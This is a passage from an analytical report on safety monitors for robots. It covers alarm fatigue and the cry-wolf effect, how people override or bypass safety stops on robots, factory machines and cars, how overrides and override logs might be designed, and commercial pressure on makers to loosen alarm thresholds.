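
A false alarm can also change how people respond to the next alarm. Someone who has walked over to the table-clearing robot 20 times and found nothing wrong may take longer the next time, or not go at all. Part of the harm from false alarms therefore comes later, when the monitor detects a danger and nobody deals with it.

### Fatigue, overload, discounting and complacency

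Alarm fatigue is a loss of sensitivity to alarms after repeated exposure. People may then fail to notice an alarm or take longer to respond to it (Issitt, *Alarm Fatigue*, 2024). Alarm fatigue is easy to confuse with three other problems that call for different remedies.

| Problem | What the operator does | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm fatigue | Stops noticing alarms or reacts late | Fewer alarms |
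| Overload | Tries to answer, but has too many alarms waiting | More operators or fewer requests |
| Rational discounting | Judges that an alarm is probably false and ignores it | Higher alarm precision or a quick way to check |
| Complacency | Doesn't look at robots that raise no alarm | Regular checks of silent robots |

Operators seem to have been overloaded during the San Francisco blackout, since their answers slowed when requests rose sharply. Overload ends when the queue clears, but a fatigued operator may still respond slowly when there are few requests.

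Discounting alarms because many are false is hard to tell from fatigue, since both leave alarms unanswered. But discounting can be the right decision. If nine alarms in ten are false, and responding to a false alarm does as much harm as missing a real problem, the operator should ignore them all. An operator who discounts alarms for this reason should start responding again after learning that the monitor has improved, but one who no longer notices alarms may not.

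Complacency comes from too much trust. In *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation*, Wickens, Clegg and colleagues (2015) studied the first failure of an aid that had worked correctly many times. They distinguish complacency, which appears when the aid fails to give advice, from automation bias, which appears when its advice is wrong. An operator whose monitor has caught every problem for months is therefore at risk of complacency, even if the monitor rarely raises false alarms.

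### How often people respond to unreliable alarms

People respond to alarms less often when a smaller share of them are true. In *Human Probability Matching Behaviour In Response To Alarms Of Varying Reliability*, Bliss, Gilson and Deaton (1995) gave 138 students a demanding task and interrupted it with alarms, of which 25, 50 or 75 percent were true. About 90 percent of the students matched their response rate to the share of alarms they expected to be true. The other 10 percent responded to all of the alarms or none.

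Matching is a poor strategy for anyone who can't tell true alarms from false ones. Suppose 30 percent of alarms are true and both kinds of error are equally bad. An operator who ignores every alarm is right 70 percent of the time, while one who matches, by responding to a random 30 percent, is right only 58 percent of the time (0.3 × 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.7). If a miss is far worse than a needless response, the operator should respond to every alarm, and matching leaves 70 percent of the true alarms unanswered.

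Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, tested a wider range of alarm precision. They had 56 students run a simulated chemical plant, where an alarm flagged containers that might be faulty. The students also had to do arithmetic and couldn't check whether an alarm was true. When 10 percent of alarms were true, the students responded to about 16 percent of them in the second half of the experiment. When 70 or 90 percent were true, they responded to almost all.

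The averages don't show how much people differed. Of the 35 students whose alarms were true half the time or less, 16 ignored more than 90 percent of them, 16 responded to some, and three responded to nearly all.

Psychologists call this the cry-wolf effect, in which people ignore alarms because earlier ones were false. But the experiment shows more clearly that people discount alarms they know are unreliable than that they tire of them. Each half lasted only 13 minutes, and the researchers had told the students exactly how often the alarm was wrong. Students lost the same number of points for a miss as for a needless response, so those with mostly false alarms scored more by ignoring them. A robot operator who knows that a miss costs 250 times as much as a false stop has good reason to respond even when 99 alarms in 100 are false. The experiment can't show whether the operator would keep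 responding for a whole shift.

### Checking before responding

The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared when people could check whether an alarm was true. In another experiment, Manzey and colleagues let 80 students open an image that always showed whether the container was faulty. Checking took about eight seconds. Even when 90 percent of their alarms were false, students checked most of them, and their decisions about alarms were right 98 percent of the time.

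Students whose alarms were more often true made more mistakes, partly because they followed more alarms without checking. When 70 percent of alarms were true, only 82 percent of decisions were right. But checking took time away from other work. Among students whose alarms were true half the time or less, those who could check completed about 19 percent fewer arithmetic tasks than those who couldn't.

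Slowing the check to 14 seconds had little effect, and only three of 60 students ignored more than 80 percent of alarms. Adding a third task had a larger effect. Students whose alarms were true 10 percent of the time went back to ignoring most of them, although those whose alarms were true 30 percent of the time still checked most of theirs.

These results could explain why some studies find a strong cry-wolf effect and others don't. Two operators with equally unreliable alarms may behave very differently if only one has the time and the means to check them. Operators may therefore respond less well when a company gives each of them more robots, even if the monitor doesn't change.

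The laboratory check was also always accurate, whereas an operator looking through a robot's camera can make mistakes. The Waymo agent responded to the request but wrongly said that a school bus had no active signals.

### Compliance and reliance

Operators have to decide how far to trust a monitor's alarms and how far to trust its silence. In *On the Relation Between Reliance and Compliance*, Wiczorek, Meyer and Guenzler use Meyer's earlier terms *compliance*, the tendency to act when there is an alarm, and *reliance*, the tendency to take no action when there isn't one.

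In theory, false alarms should reduce only compliance, which should depend on alarm precision, and misses should reduce only reliance, which should depend on how often silence is correct. When 2 percent of episodes are out of domain, the table-clearing robot's monitor has an alarm precision of 27 percent, but its silence is correct 99.8 percent of the time. An operator who knew both figures would doubt every alarm but still leave a robot alone when its monitor was silent.

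Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, found that people don't neatly separate compliance from reliance. Their 32 students used a joystick to keep a drifting target centred while watching a hard-to-read gauge, which showed a failure in 40 of 80 trials. One group had no aid and another had a perfect one. A third group had an aid that caught every failure but raised 32 false alarms. The fourth had an aid that never raised a false alarm but missed 32 failures. Both imperfect aids were therefore right in 60 percent of trials.

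| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seconds to report a failure* | 0.91 | 0.41 | 1.69 | 0.37 |

*With an aid, only failures that triggered an alarm.

Students whose aid gave false alarms still responded to 93 percent of true ones, but they took about four times as long as students with the perfect aid and were slower even than those with no aid. Dixon and colleagues think they were checking the gauge before responding. When the aid missed events, people didn't respond more slowly to the alarms it did give.

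False alarms also reduced reliance. Students could have concentrated on the joystick when the aid was silent, but those with false alarms steered worse than those with the perfect aid, presumably because they kept looking at the gauge. This fits an earlier experiment in *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, where Wickens, Dixon and colleagues tracked pilots' eyes during simulated drone flights. As Dixon and colleagues summarize it, frequent false alarms drew pilots' attention to the instruments and away from their other tasks.

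These aids each made only one kind of error, but Wiczorek and colleagues tested aids that made both. They asked 60 students to look for the digit 3 in blurred images after a red cue, which warned of a 3, or a green cue, which indicated there was none. In two of the groups, 90 percent of the green cues were right. Students relied on the green cues in the group where 95 percent of the red cues were right, but not at all in the group where only 75 percent were. Errors in the green cues didn't affect how much students complied with the red ones.

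Wiczorek and colleagues suggest that people may be more afraid of misses, and so stop relying on the aid's silence when they lose trust in the aid for any reason. Another possible explanation is that people notice false alarms more easily than misses, but the researchers told the students after every image whether they had been right, so both errors were easy to notice.

Manzey and colleagues found no such spillover. Their students relied on silence most when it was most accurate, even though alarms were then least accurate. The results may differ because Dixon's gauge was always in view, while checking a container in Manzey's study took eight seconds. An operator who distrusts the monitor may keep glancing at video that is already on the screen but not bother to open a separate page.

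If the spillover occurs among robot operators, false alarms further reduce the number of robots one person can handle, because the operator also spends time watching robots that are working normally.

### Alarm counts in hospitals

Hospitals have some of the best counts of alarms in real workplaces. According to Issitt, Boston Medical Center cut the number of alarms its staff heard by 89 percent, from 87,829 a week to 9,967, or from about one every seven seconds to one a minute. Many nurses said they could spend more time caring for patients, and satisfaction rose among patients and physicians.

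This is good evidence that the alarms had been a burden, but weaker evidence about fatigue, because the figures don't show how often staff responded before and after the change, or how many of the removed alarms were true. Issitt reports that the Joint Commission, which accredits US hospitals, linked alarm fatigue to 80 deaths and 13 severe injuries between 2009 and 2012. Some of those cases may also have involved overload, since a nurse busy with one patient can't answer another patient's alarm.

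Alarm fatigue may be harder to notice in robot operators than in nurses. A nurse can leave an alarm ringing, but a stopped robot usually waits until someone answers. A tired operator might therefore tap "continue" on every request without looking. The response rate would stay at 100 percent, so a company also has to measure whether the answers are right.

### What is known about robot operators

Experiments with robots don't yet show a clear cry-wolf effect, and some show that alarms help. In *Effects of Alarms on Control of Robot Teams*, Chien, Wang and colleagues (2011) had people direct robots in a search-and-rescue task. One group had no alarms, one saw every alarm, and one saw only the most important alarm. The three groups searched about the same area and found about as many victims. People who saw every alarm were fastest to notice both robot failures and victims in the cameras' view.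 Hiding the less important alarms, which was meant to limit workload, didn't help. But the experiment compared ways of displaying alarms, so it doesn't show how operators would respond if most alarms were false.

In a Coventry University study, *Do Not Adjust Your Set!*, Bogg and Birrell (2026) had 24 people watch videos from three to nine automated vehicles at a time, in 15-minute trials, and call for help when a vehicle seemed stuck. Once a vehicle had stood still for 10 seconds, the border of its video usually turned amber. The researchers had told participants that amber meant the stop was probably temporary.

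People in Bogg and Birrell's study intervened more when the amber alert was missing, whether or not the vehicle needed help, although the researchers had expected them to overlook more problems. So the alert prevented needless interventions, but also some that the researchers wanted. Bogg and Birrell think the alert reassured people that the vehicle was aware of its situation. Timing may also have affected the result, because the researchers removed the alert only from a vehicle's last stop in each trial.

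Written messages mattered more than the colour. People helped a vehicle 92 percent of the time when there was a help request and left it alone 94 percent of the time when there wasn't. Compliance was high, but each person supervised vehicles for only an hour in total.

Operators also make mistakes without alarms. In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) showed 27 people a simulated robot exploring tunnels. Novices stepped in earlier than experienced operators, and their interventions did not significantly increase the area the robot explored. Most participants preferred the robot to ask for help.

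There is very little evidence about robot operators over long shifts. In Dixon's experiment, participants in the false-alarm group heard 72 alarms in 40 minutes, and the CSIRO field test of learned alerts used 10-minute sessions. If two operators share 100 requests an hour from a fleet of table-clearing robots, each handles about 400 in an eight-hour shift and 2,000 in a week. Tests this short can't show whether operators give the thousandth request the same attention as the tenth.

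Discounting is therefore reasonably well established in the laboratory, and it would be surprising if robot operators didn't do it too. Alarm fatigue in the narrow sense, a loss of sensitivity that builds up over weeks, is plausible for them but largely unmeasured.

### When a stricter monitor lets more harm through

The basic cost rule assumes that somebody acts on every alarm. Let r be the share of alarms that people act on properly. An alarm that calls a person is then worth raising only when:

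p / (1 − p) > cost of a false alarm / (r × cost of a miss)

If a false alarm costs $2 and a missed danger costs $500, the break-even odds of danger are 1 to 250 when people act on every alarm and 1 to 125 when they act on half. This assumes that a false alarm costs the same whether or not anyone acts on it, for example because the robot stops either way. If ignored false alarms cost nothing, the share of alarms people act on (r) cancels out, and the break-even odds stay at 1 to 250.

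A larger effect comes from the fall in r as false alarms increase. One more false alarm then makes people less likely to act on all the true ones:

full cost of a false alarm = direct cost + true alarms × cost of a miss × fall in r

Suppose the monitor raises 3.6 true alarms a day, as it did at the middle threshold, and one more false alarm a day lowers r by half a percentage point. The drop in r adds 3.6 × $500 × 0.005 = $9 to the false alarm's direct cost of $2, for a total of $11. If r is 0.9, the break-even odds become 11 / (0.9 × 500), or about 1 to 41. The maker should therefore tolerate about 41 false alarms for one more true one, rather than 250.

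The share of dangers that people deal with is the detection rate multiplied by r, so a falling r can cancel out the gain from a lower threshold. The table shows what would happen to the fleet that runs 200 episodes a day if operators matched their response rate to alarm precision, as most of the students in Bliss's experiment did. It assumes that 2 percent of episodes are out of domain and that operators can't tell true alarms from false ones.

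| Threshold | Detection rate | Alarm precision | Dangers dealt with if people act on every alarm | Dangers dealt with if people match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 70% | 59% | 70% | 41% |
| Middle | 90% | 27% | 90% | 24% |
| Low | 98% | 7% | 98% | 7% |

If people act on every alarm, the low threshold is cheapest, at $138 a day. If they instead match their response rate to the share of alarms that are real, it becomes the most expensive, at about $1,860 a day, compared with about $1,180 for the high threshold. The low threshold still detects the most dangers, but it then lets the most harm through because people ignore many of its alarms.

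Exact matching is a pessimistic assumption for a kitchen, because operators who can see the table and have time to look would probably act on far more alarms. Before raising the alarm threshold, a maker should measure r at more than one setting. Otherwise, a company that wants fewer interruptions could use alarm fatigue as an excuse for a less sensitive monitor.

The argument is much weaker for automatic stops, which protect people even if nobody responds. A person matters only at the restart, and only if the danger is still there. If a share s of dangers passes while the robot is standing still, and people check properly before a share r of restarts, the stop prevents harm in this share of detected cases:

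s + (1 − s) × r

A child who reaches across the table will probably have moved away before anyone restarts the robot, but a glass cup will still be there. If half of the dangers pass before the restart and r is 27 percent, the stop prevents harm in about 64 percent of detected cases, compared with 27 percent for an alarm that only calls a person. This advantage is lost if someone disables the monitor.

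The argument also fails when r doesn't depend on precision, such as when operators must respond to every alarm. Manzey and colleagues recommend clear and binding orders where a miss would be much worse than a false alarm, citing collision-avoidance alerts in airliners as an example. Such an order makes a response more likely, but it can't ensure that a tired operator looks carefully.

### Designing alarms that people answer

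The best-supported remedy is to make alarms quick to check. The table-clearing robot could send a picture of the object that triggered the alarm, with the arm's position marked, so that the operator doesn't have to search through live video. At 50 requests an hour, eight-second checks would take up about seven minutes of each hour. The operator needs to have that time free, because extra work brought back the cry-wolf effect even when people could check the alarms.

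When people can't check whether an alarm is true, Manzey and colleagues advise automating the response if more than half of the alarms are true, because people would respond to nearly all of them anyway. That cutoff suits cases where a miss and a false alarm do equal harm, so it is far too high where a miss does much more harm than a false stop.

Graded alarms distinguish likely dangers from doubtful ones. Manzey and colleagues cite research in which such alarms improved decisions when people had no other information. Suppose the table-clearing fleet raises a red alarm above the high threshold and a yellow one between the middle and high thresholds. Each day it would raise about 2.8 true and 2 false red alarms, and 0.8 true and 7.8 false yellow ones. If operators respond to each colour as often as it is correct, they deal with 43 percent of dangers, compared with 24 percent with a single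 alarm at the middle threshold.

Nearly all of this gain comes from the red alarms. Operators ignore most yellow alarms, so the yellow alarms lead them to deal with only about one more danger every two weeks. It may be better for the robot to pause or slow down at a yellow alarm without calling anyone.

A warning must also look different from a normal status light. Issitt describes a 1974 report on machines that warmed hypothermia patients. The machines' lights blinked both during normal operation and when there was a risk of burns, so nurses stopped paying attention to them and missed the warnings.

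A maker could show the likelihood of danger as a number, but many robots' confidence scores are inaccurate, and people may use a low number as a reason to ignore the alarm. The students in the chemical plant knew the precision of their alarms, and many ignored the unreliable ones. An operator who reads "2 percent" should also see what could go wrong, since a 2 percent risk is high for a burn but trivial for a dropped spoon.

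Grouping works well when many alarms have the same cause. If 50 robots stop because of the same Christmas cup, one message that lists them all is less tiring than 50 separate ones. But the operator may dismiss the whole group when one robot has stopped for a different reason. The software should group alarms by what triggered them, not just by time, and operators should still be able to see each robot. The results of Chien and colleagues are a reason not to hide alarms simply because others rank higher.

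Explanations can prevent needless interventions. In the Coventry study, more than half of the needless interventions occurred while passengers were getting in or out, and participants asked for more information about what the passengers were doing. A message such as "waiting for a passenger to close the door" would tell the operator why the vehicle was still stopped. But a wrong explanation could reassure an operator who should intervene.

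Bogg and Birrell suggest that a vehicle should send a confirming message when all is well and none when it is unsure. This may work for someone watching a few screens, who will notice that a message is missing. It seems risky for an operator with 40 robots, because a missing message is easy to overlook and could mean that the connection has failed. A robot should instead send an explicit message when it is unsure.

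## How users override and bypass robot stops

An operator who distrusts a monitor may ignore its alarms, but a user who wants the robot to finish a task, such as cleaning a table, often goes further and makes it continue after a stop. Users can do this in several ways, some of which remove more protection than others.

| Act | What the person does | Protection lost |
|---|---|---|
| Answering without looking | Dismisses the alarm without checking the scene | None, as long as the robot stays stopped |
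| Overriding | Tells the robot to continue despite one stop | That stop |
| Silencing | Mutes the monitor for a set time, such as an hour | Every alarm in that time |
| Bypassing | Disables the monitor so that it cannot act | Every alarm until someone restores it |

Overriding a stop can be reasonable. If the user looks at the table, moves a glass cup out of reach and lets the robot continue, the stop has served its purpose. Silencing or bypassing the monitor is riskier because the user decides to let the robot continue before knowing what the monitor would have detected.

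### One button for two decisions

Suppose the table-clearing robot stops at a glass cup and sends its owner a message with a large "continue" button. The owner is on the sofa and presses the button without looking, just to dismiss the message. This also releases the arm, which overrides the stop.

With the middle threshold and a base rate of 0.2 percent, a robot that clears the table three times a day makes about 55 false stops and 2 true ones a year. An owner who presses "continue" without looking four times in five will override 1.6 of the 2 true stops. If the message had a separate "seen" button that left the robot stopped, tapping it without looking would only leave the table half cleared. People could learn to tap both buttons in a row, so the maker should put a picture of the cup between them.

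Remote operators can make the same mistake. The Waymo agent's wrong answer about the school bus, for example, had the effect of an override.

People silence the monitor after several stops in a row, which are most likely when guests have come and the table is full of unfamiliar glasses. If one party dinner in five is out of domain, compared with one in 500 dinners overall, silencing the monitor for a party is 100 times as risky as silencing it on a random evening.

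### Guards on factory machines

The best evidence on bypassing safety stops comes from factories, where guards keep people away from moving parts. Many guards have an interlock, a switch that stops the machine when someone opens the guard. Workers can bypass the interlock by removing it or bridging its contacts.

*Bypassing and defeating protective devices of machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) describes a German study of metalworking companies. The study collected 940 questionnaires, mostly from safety experts, who estimated that workers had permanently defeated 14 percent of protective devices and temporarily defeated another 23 percent. Inspectors also examined 202 actual cases. Some machines had operating modes that nobody could use without defeating a device. Operators rated the danger of defeating a device much lower than inspectors did.

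*Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* reports a survey that DGUV, the umbrella body of Germany's accident insurers, ran between 2020 and 2022. In it, 839 respondents estimated that 27.2 percent of machines had a defeated safeguard, 17.2 percent temporarily and 10 percent permanently.

The fall from 37 to 27 percent doesn't show that bypassing has become rarer, because the earlier survey counted devices in metalworking and the later one counted machines in all sectors. A machine with one of its four guards disabled would count as one bypassed device in four in the earlier survey, but as a bypassed machine in the later one. In wood and metal companies, the closest match to the earlier sample, the later figure was 39.6 percent. Both surveys also rely on estimates, and DGUV recruited respondents partly through safety seminars and social media, which may have attracted people who already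 saw bypassing as a problem.

The later survey better shows when people bypass safeguards. Respondents most often named troubleshooting (63 percent), followed by setup (52 percent) and repair (51 percent), all tasks in which workers need to see the machine move. About 45 percent said people frequently or permanently defeated movable guards, compared with 15 percent for devices such as light barriers, which get in the way less.

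These results probably carry over to robots in a general way, but none of the survey's 16 questions was about robots. A robot monitor that rarely raises false alarms is more like a light barrier, since neither interferes until it detects something, while a monitor that stops the robot at every second dinner is more like a gate that the worker has to keep opening.

In a small study of computer-controlled machine tools by HSE, Britain's workplace safety regulator, managers and operators also felt that defeating interlocks was normal (*Identifying the human factors associated with the defeating of interlocks*). The findings may not apply to the whole industry.

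### Scoring the incentive to bypass

Designers can estimate in advance how much people would gain by bypassing a protective device. *A new app* (2018), from the German insurers' research institute IFA, describes the institute's method. An assessor lists every protective device on a machine and every task people do with it, then records what people would gain by bypassing each device during each task, such as faster work or a better view. Even a small gain counts as an incentive to bypass the device.

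Before ranking the gains from defeating a protective device, the assessor asks whether the machine's operating mode permits the task and whether a person can do the task without defeating the device. If either answer is no, IFA considers the machine unsafe, however small the other incentives are.

The method was made for machine tools, but a maker could apply it to the table-clearing robot's domain monitor:

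| Task | Permitted? | Possible with the monitor on? | Gain from bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear plates and mugs | Yes | Yes, with an occasional false stop | A few minutes a week |
| Clear plates around a glass | Yes | No, because the robot stops completely | A mostly cleared table |
| Clear the glass too | No | No | A fully cleared table |

The maker can fix the problem in the row about plates around a glass without changing the threshold. If the robot left the glass where it was and cleared everything else, the owner would have much less reason to bypass the monitor. The problem in the last row is harder to fix because families use glasses. The maker would have to validate the robot on glasses or make it very clear before the sale that someone else has to clear them.

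*Testing and Improving an ISO 14119-Inspired Tool to Prevent Bypassing Safeguards* describes a tool that lists 72 possible incentives to bypass safeguards. People who tried it found that the incentives could change enormously from one activity to another, and that some were hard to rate because they had little to do with the activity. The maker of a home robot would get more from a short list of tasks it has watched families do than from a long list of incentives.

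The international standard for interlocks, ISO 14119, includes IFA's method and asks designers to reduce the incentive before making a device harder to defeat. Fortress Safety's *ISO 14119 (2013)*, an account by a maker of interlocks, sets out four steps:

1. Apply the standard's basic requirements for choosing and fitting the device.
2. Ask whether anyone would foreseeably want to defeat it. If not, stop there.
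3. If so, remove or reduce the reason, for example with special modes for setup, fault finding or maintenance.
4. If a reason remains, take further measures that make the device harder to defeat.

Fortress Safety argues that designers who concentrate on the last step only move the problem elsewhere. The idea of special modes predates the 2013 edition. ISO (2007) noted that alternative modes of operation can remove the temptation to defeat a device. The current edition, ISO's *Safety of machinery* (2024), still has a chapter on minimizing the motivation to defeat, but its annex on that motivation is informative, so it sets no requirements. The standard covers interlocks on guards, so a maker of robot monitors would be applying its reasoning by analogy.

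### Warnings that drivers switch off

Cars offer better evidence than factories in one respect, because researchers can look at the settings instead of asking for estimates. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a US research body funded by insurers, checked cars that owners had brought to dealers for service. Its *Lane maintenance systems still a turnoff for many drivers* (2017) reports that only 51 percent of 983 cars had their lane system on. These systems warn drivers who drift out of their lane, steer them back, or both. Other crash-avoidance systems, such as front crash prevention, were on in at least 90 percent of the cars that had them.

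Hostility to safety devices doesn't fully explain why drivers turn lane alerts off. Ian Reagan, who led the study, says the alerts can sound fairly often in normal driving when there is no imminent danger. Vibrating warnings were on in 54 percent of cars, compared with 46 percent for audible ones.

Cox, Reagan and Cicchino (2024), in *Drivers’ use of front crash prevention, lane departure warning and prevention*, repeated the exercise with 2,384 cars from six manufacturers.

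| System, 2023 | Share of cars with it on |
|---|---|
| Automatic emergency braking | 93% |
| Lane warning or steering | 87% |
| Visual speed warning | 70% |
| Audible speed warning | 14% |

The rise in use from 51 to 87 percent is partly due to which cars were sampled. Mazda and Volvo drivers mostly leave lane systems on, and each brand made up about a third of the later sample. But use also rose within each of Ford, Honda and Volvo. By 2023, nearly all the cars could steer back into the lane as well as warn the driver, and most manufacturers had replaced beeps with vibration. Hyundai and Kia, the two that still relied mainly on sounds, had the most cars with the system off.

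Lane systems controlled through a settings menu were 15 percent more likely to be on than those with an off button, after the researchers adjusted for manufacturer and other differences. A little extra effort seems to keep some people from switching a system off, though the study observed existing cars and didn't assign drivers to a design.

The 14 percent figure for audible speed warnings doesn't show how many drivers rejected them. A 2017 Mazda manual shows that the warning was off by default, and only 2 percent of the Mazdas had the sound on. Many of these drivers may never have tried it. The braking figure covers only the 293 cars in which drivers could switch the system off and keep it off, which most newer models don't allow.

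This suggests that robot makers should ship monitors switched on, and should count people who turn them off separately from people who never turned them on.

### Who is at fault for a bypass

KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012), a German newsletter article on safety standards, traces much of the bypassing in factories to machines that offer no safe way to do setup or troubleshooting. From there it is a short step to blaming the designer for the bypass. The argument depends on these claims:

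1. People bypass a device because it blocks or slows normal work.
2. The designer could have foreseen this.
3. The designer could have offered a safe way to do the work.
4. Someone who could foresee and prevent a bypass is at fault for it.

Good evidence supports the claim that people bypass safeguards that block their work. The claim fits the tasks that German safety experts named, and it explains why drivers left collision warnings on but switched lane warnings off. A trade-press report on the HSE research, *Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks*, also identifies poor machine design as a major influence and notes that operators often found guards impractical.

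Some people bypass devices that rarely interfere. About one respondent in seven in the German survey said colleagues frequently or permanently defeated light barriers and similar devices, which people generally find less of a hindrance. In the 2023 car study, 14 percent of Ford F-150 pickups had front crash prevention switched off. This isn't clearly carelessness, because Ford lets owners switch the system off in case they fit a snowplow.

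Designers can't easily deny that bypassing is foreseeable, since IFA offers a method for predicting incentives to bypass as a free app. It is harder to show that a safe alternative was available. A machine-tool maker can add a slow setup mode, but the maker of a domain monitor can't provide a validated way to clear glasses if it has never validated the robot on glasses. It can only limit the inconvenience, for example by having the robot clear everything else.

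The claim about fault is the weakest if it means that nobody else is to blame. Half of the DGUV respondents said a superior had known about a defeated safeguard in their company. Where superiors tolerated this, respondents estimated that 33 percent of machines had defeated safeguards, compared with 22.9 percent where superiors didn't. Respondents were also more likely to report an accident caused by defeating a safeguard where superiors tolerated it (36.8 percent, compared with 17.9 percent). Tolerance may not explain the whole difference, because the same people supplied both answers and some superiors may have learned of the bypass only because of the accident. Still, managers have some control over bypassing. Manufacturers' staff also set a bad example, as one respondent in five had seen them defeat safeguards while installing or servicing a machine.

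A bypass can also hurt someone who had no part in it. DGUV considers permanent bypasses especially dangerous because other people may not know the safeguard is gone. A parent who disables a robot's monitor also removes that safeguard for their child.

It makes sense to judge a monitor's designer by how many people bypass it, and a particular user by what that person knew. If one household in 50 disables the monitor, the designer should ask what is unusual about that household, but if 20 in 50 do, the designer should assume that the monitor stops the robot too often or that the robot offers no other way to get the table cleared.

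### Designing an override

An owner who can't override a robot's stops has a strong reason to bypass the monitor, so the maker has to decide what kind of override to offer. The easiest option should be the one that removes the least protection. Continuing past one stop should be easier than silencing the monitor for an evening, which should be easier than disabling it.

When a user overrides a stop for a glass cup, the override should end with the episode and cover only that cup, so that the robot still stops for a candle. Expiry limits the harm from forgetting to remove an override. *Engineering firm prosecuted for guard interlock failings* describes a British case in which a machinist almost lost a finger on a milling machine whose door interlock someone had disabled at least two years earlier.

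Some Mazdas have a button that switches off several assistance systems, including the lane system, until the driver next starts the car. The permanent setting is in a menu. None of the 254 cars with this design had the lane system permanently off, but only 1 percent of 452 Mazdas without the button did, so this doesn't prove that the temporary button keeps drivers from turning the system off permanently. Cox and colleagues also couldn't see how often drivers pressed the button, so they couldn't tell whether some drivers bypassed the system on every trip.

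Overrides that expire become a nuisance when false stops are common. Overriding one false stop a week takes almost no time, but someone who has to do it ten times a day will look for a way to bypass the stops permanently.

Requiring users to explain why it is safe to continue before they override a stop makes them pause, and their answers could help the robot's maker. But someone in a hurry will pick the first reason in the list, so a long form may neither make users think nor give the maker useful data. It is better to ask something users can answer only by looking, such as which of three objects the robot stopped for.

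An override can let a robot keep moving, but only slowly. The kinetic energy of a moving arm rises with the square of its speed, so at a quarter of normal speed it carries one-sixteenth of the energy. This makes a collision much less harmful and gives people more time to react. Slowing the arm doesn't help if a glass slips from the gripper, because the glass falls just as fast. A one-minute task would also take about four minutes, which may make the owner want a full bypass.

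A robot's slow mode must not depend on a device that people are likely to remove. Irwin Mitchell's *Engineering firms warned about interlocking guards*, a law firm's account of another British prosecution, states that with its guards in place the machine could have run at only 50 revolutions a minute, too slowly to fling out pieces of metal. This limit did not apply once the guards were off. A robot should therefore enforce its speed limit in the motor controller, separately from the monitor.

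Logging and reviewing overrides can reveal a forgotten bypass within a day instead of two years. Among respondents to the DGUV survey, 72 percent favored intelligent safeguards, which include control systems that can detect when a safeguard has been defeated. But logging doesn't help if the reviewer tolerates the bypasses, and half of the respondents knew of a superior who had been aware of one. In a home, the log also records when the family eats and what is on the table, so the maker should keep only the data it needs to judge the stop.

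The most sensible default for a home robot seems to be an override that lasts for one episode, limits the robot to reduced speed, and shows the user a picture of the object that caused the stop. Requiring users to give a reason is worthwhile mainly when they silence or bypass the monitor, which they should need to do much less often.

### What an override log can and can't show

The override rate alone can't show how many stops were false alarms, because people also override stops when they are impatient. Even if owners override nine stops in ten, that isn't enough reason to raise the threshold until most of those stops disappear.

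With the middle threshold and 0.2 percent of episodes out of domain, the fleet that clears 200 tables a day produces about 1,000 false alarms and 36 true ones over 100 days.

| | Users who usually look | Users who never look |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms overridden | 950 of 1,000 | 920 of 1,000 |
| True alarms overridden | 4 of 36 | 33 of 36 |
| Override rate | 92% | 92% |

Users who check a stop before responding catch almost every real problem, while users who never check let nearly all of them through. Both groups still override 92 percent of stops, because true alarms are so rare that they barely affect the overall rate.

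The override log also contains false alarms but no misses, because users can only override stops that happened. A maker that tunes the monitor on overrides alone will therefore find reasons to raise the threshold for stopping, but never to lower it. If each household's overrides set its own threshold, impatient families would end up with less protection than others.

Response times help a little in interpreting overrides. A person who overrides a stop within a second of the message has hardly had time to look, so the maker can exclude that override when evaluating the monitor. The maker should still count these instant overrides, because a large number of them suggests that people have stopped checking.

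Checking a random sample of overridden stops works better. For a domain monitor, a reviewer can compare the picture with the list of validated objects. In a sample of 200, the reviewer would expect about one true alarm among overrides by users who look, and about seven among overrides by users who don't. The maker needs the family's permission to look at these pictures. The reviewer must not know how quickly the user answered, because that could influence the judgment.

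Overrides are more informative for a monitor that predicts failure, because the robot carries on and the outcome shows whether the alarm was right. The sample is still biased, because careful users override the stops that look safest. If 2 percent of overridden episodes fail, a much higher share of all stopped episodes might have failed had they continued.

Even when false alarms have been reliably identified, raising the threshold isn't always the best fix. If most overrides involve the same blue cup, a higher threshold would make the robot less cautious about everything on the table. The maker could instead test the robot with that cup and, if it handles the cup safely, add the cup to the validated objects and recalibrate the monitor to recognize it. The robot would then no longer stop for the cup but would still stop for an unfamiliar glass.

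## Commercial pressure to loosen thresholds

Validating a robot on a new object can take days or weeks. Raising the threshold takes a minute and removes many stops at once, which pleases customers and saves operators' time. The maker may not find out for months whether the change also causes the monitor to miss more dangers.

### Ways to loosen a monitor

Loosening is any change that makes a monitor, or the people behind it, less likely to act in time. Raising the threshold is the most obvious way to do this, but a maker can get a similar effect without changing the threshold.

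| Change | Example for the table-clearing robot |
|---|---|
| Raising the threshold | The robot stops at a score of 0.3 instead of 0.2 |
| Delaying the response | The robot waits two seconds before it stops |
| Weakening the response | The robot slows down instead of stopping |
| Narrowing what is monitored | The monitor ignores objects outside the gripper's reach |
| Removing a supervisor | Nobody watches the robot during its first week in a new home |

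Loosening a threshold is sometimes justified, for example when the maker has built a better detector, its robots meet fewer unfamiliar objects than before, or false stops cost more than it expected.

In each of these cases, the maker can estimate how many extra misses the change will cause and explain why it accepts them. Loosening erodes safety when the maker counts only the stops it will avoid. The same change can therefore be sensible at one company and reckless at another. Waymo's change to its requests about dark traffic lights, for example, is justified only if its cars handle those lights well without help.

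### Why false stops are easier to see than misses

Suppose the table-clearing fleet moves from the middle threshold to the high one, and 0.2 percent of its 200 daily episodes are out of domain. False stops fall from ten a day to two. Misses rise from one every 25 days to one every eight. If one miss in ten breaks something, breakages rise from one every 250 days to one every 83.

At $2 per false stop and $500 per miss, loosening the threshold saves the maker $16 a day on false stops but loses $40 a day on misses. This mistake will look like a success because the savings appear the next morning, while the first month has a 70 percent chance of passing without a breakage. That chance was 89 percent at the old threshold, so a month without a breakage is weak evidence about which threshold is better.

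A series of small changes is even harder to judge. If a maker raises the threshold ten times and each step increases misses by 20 percent, misses become about six times as common. No single step would stand out in the records, and the maker could justify each one by arguing that the previous one did no harm.

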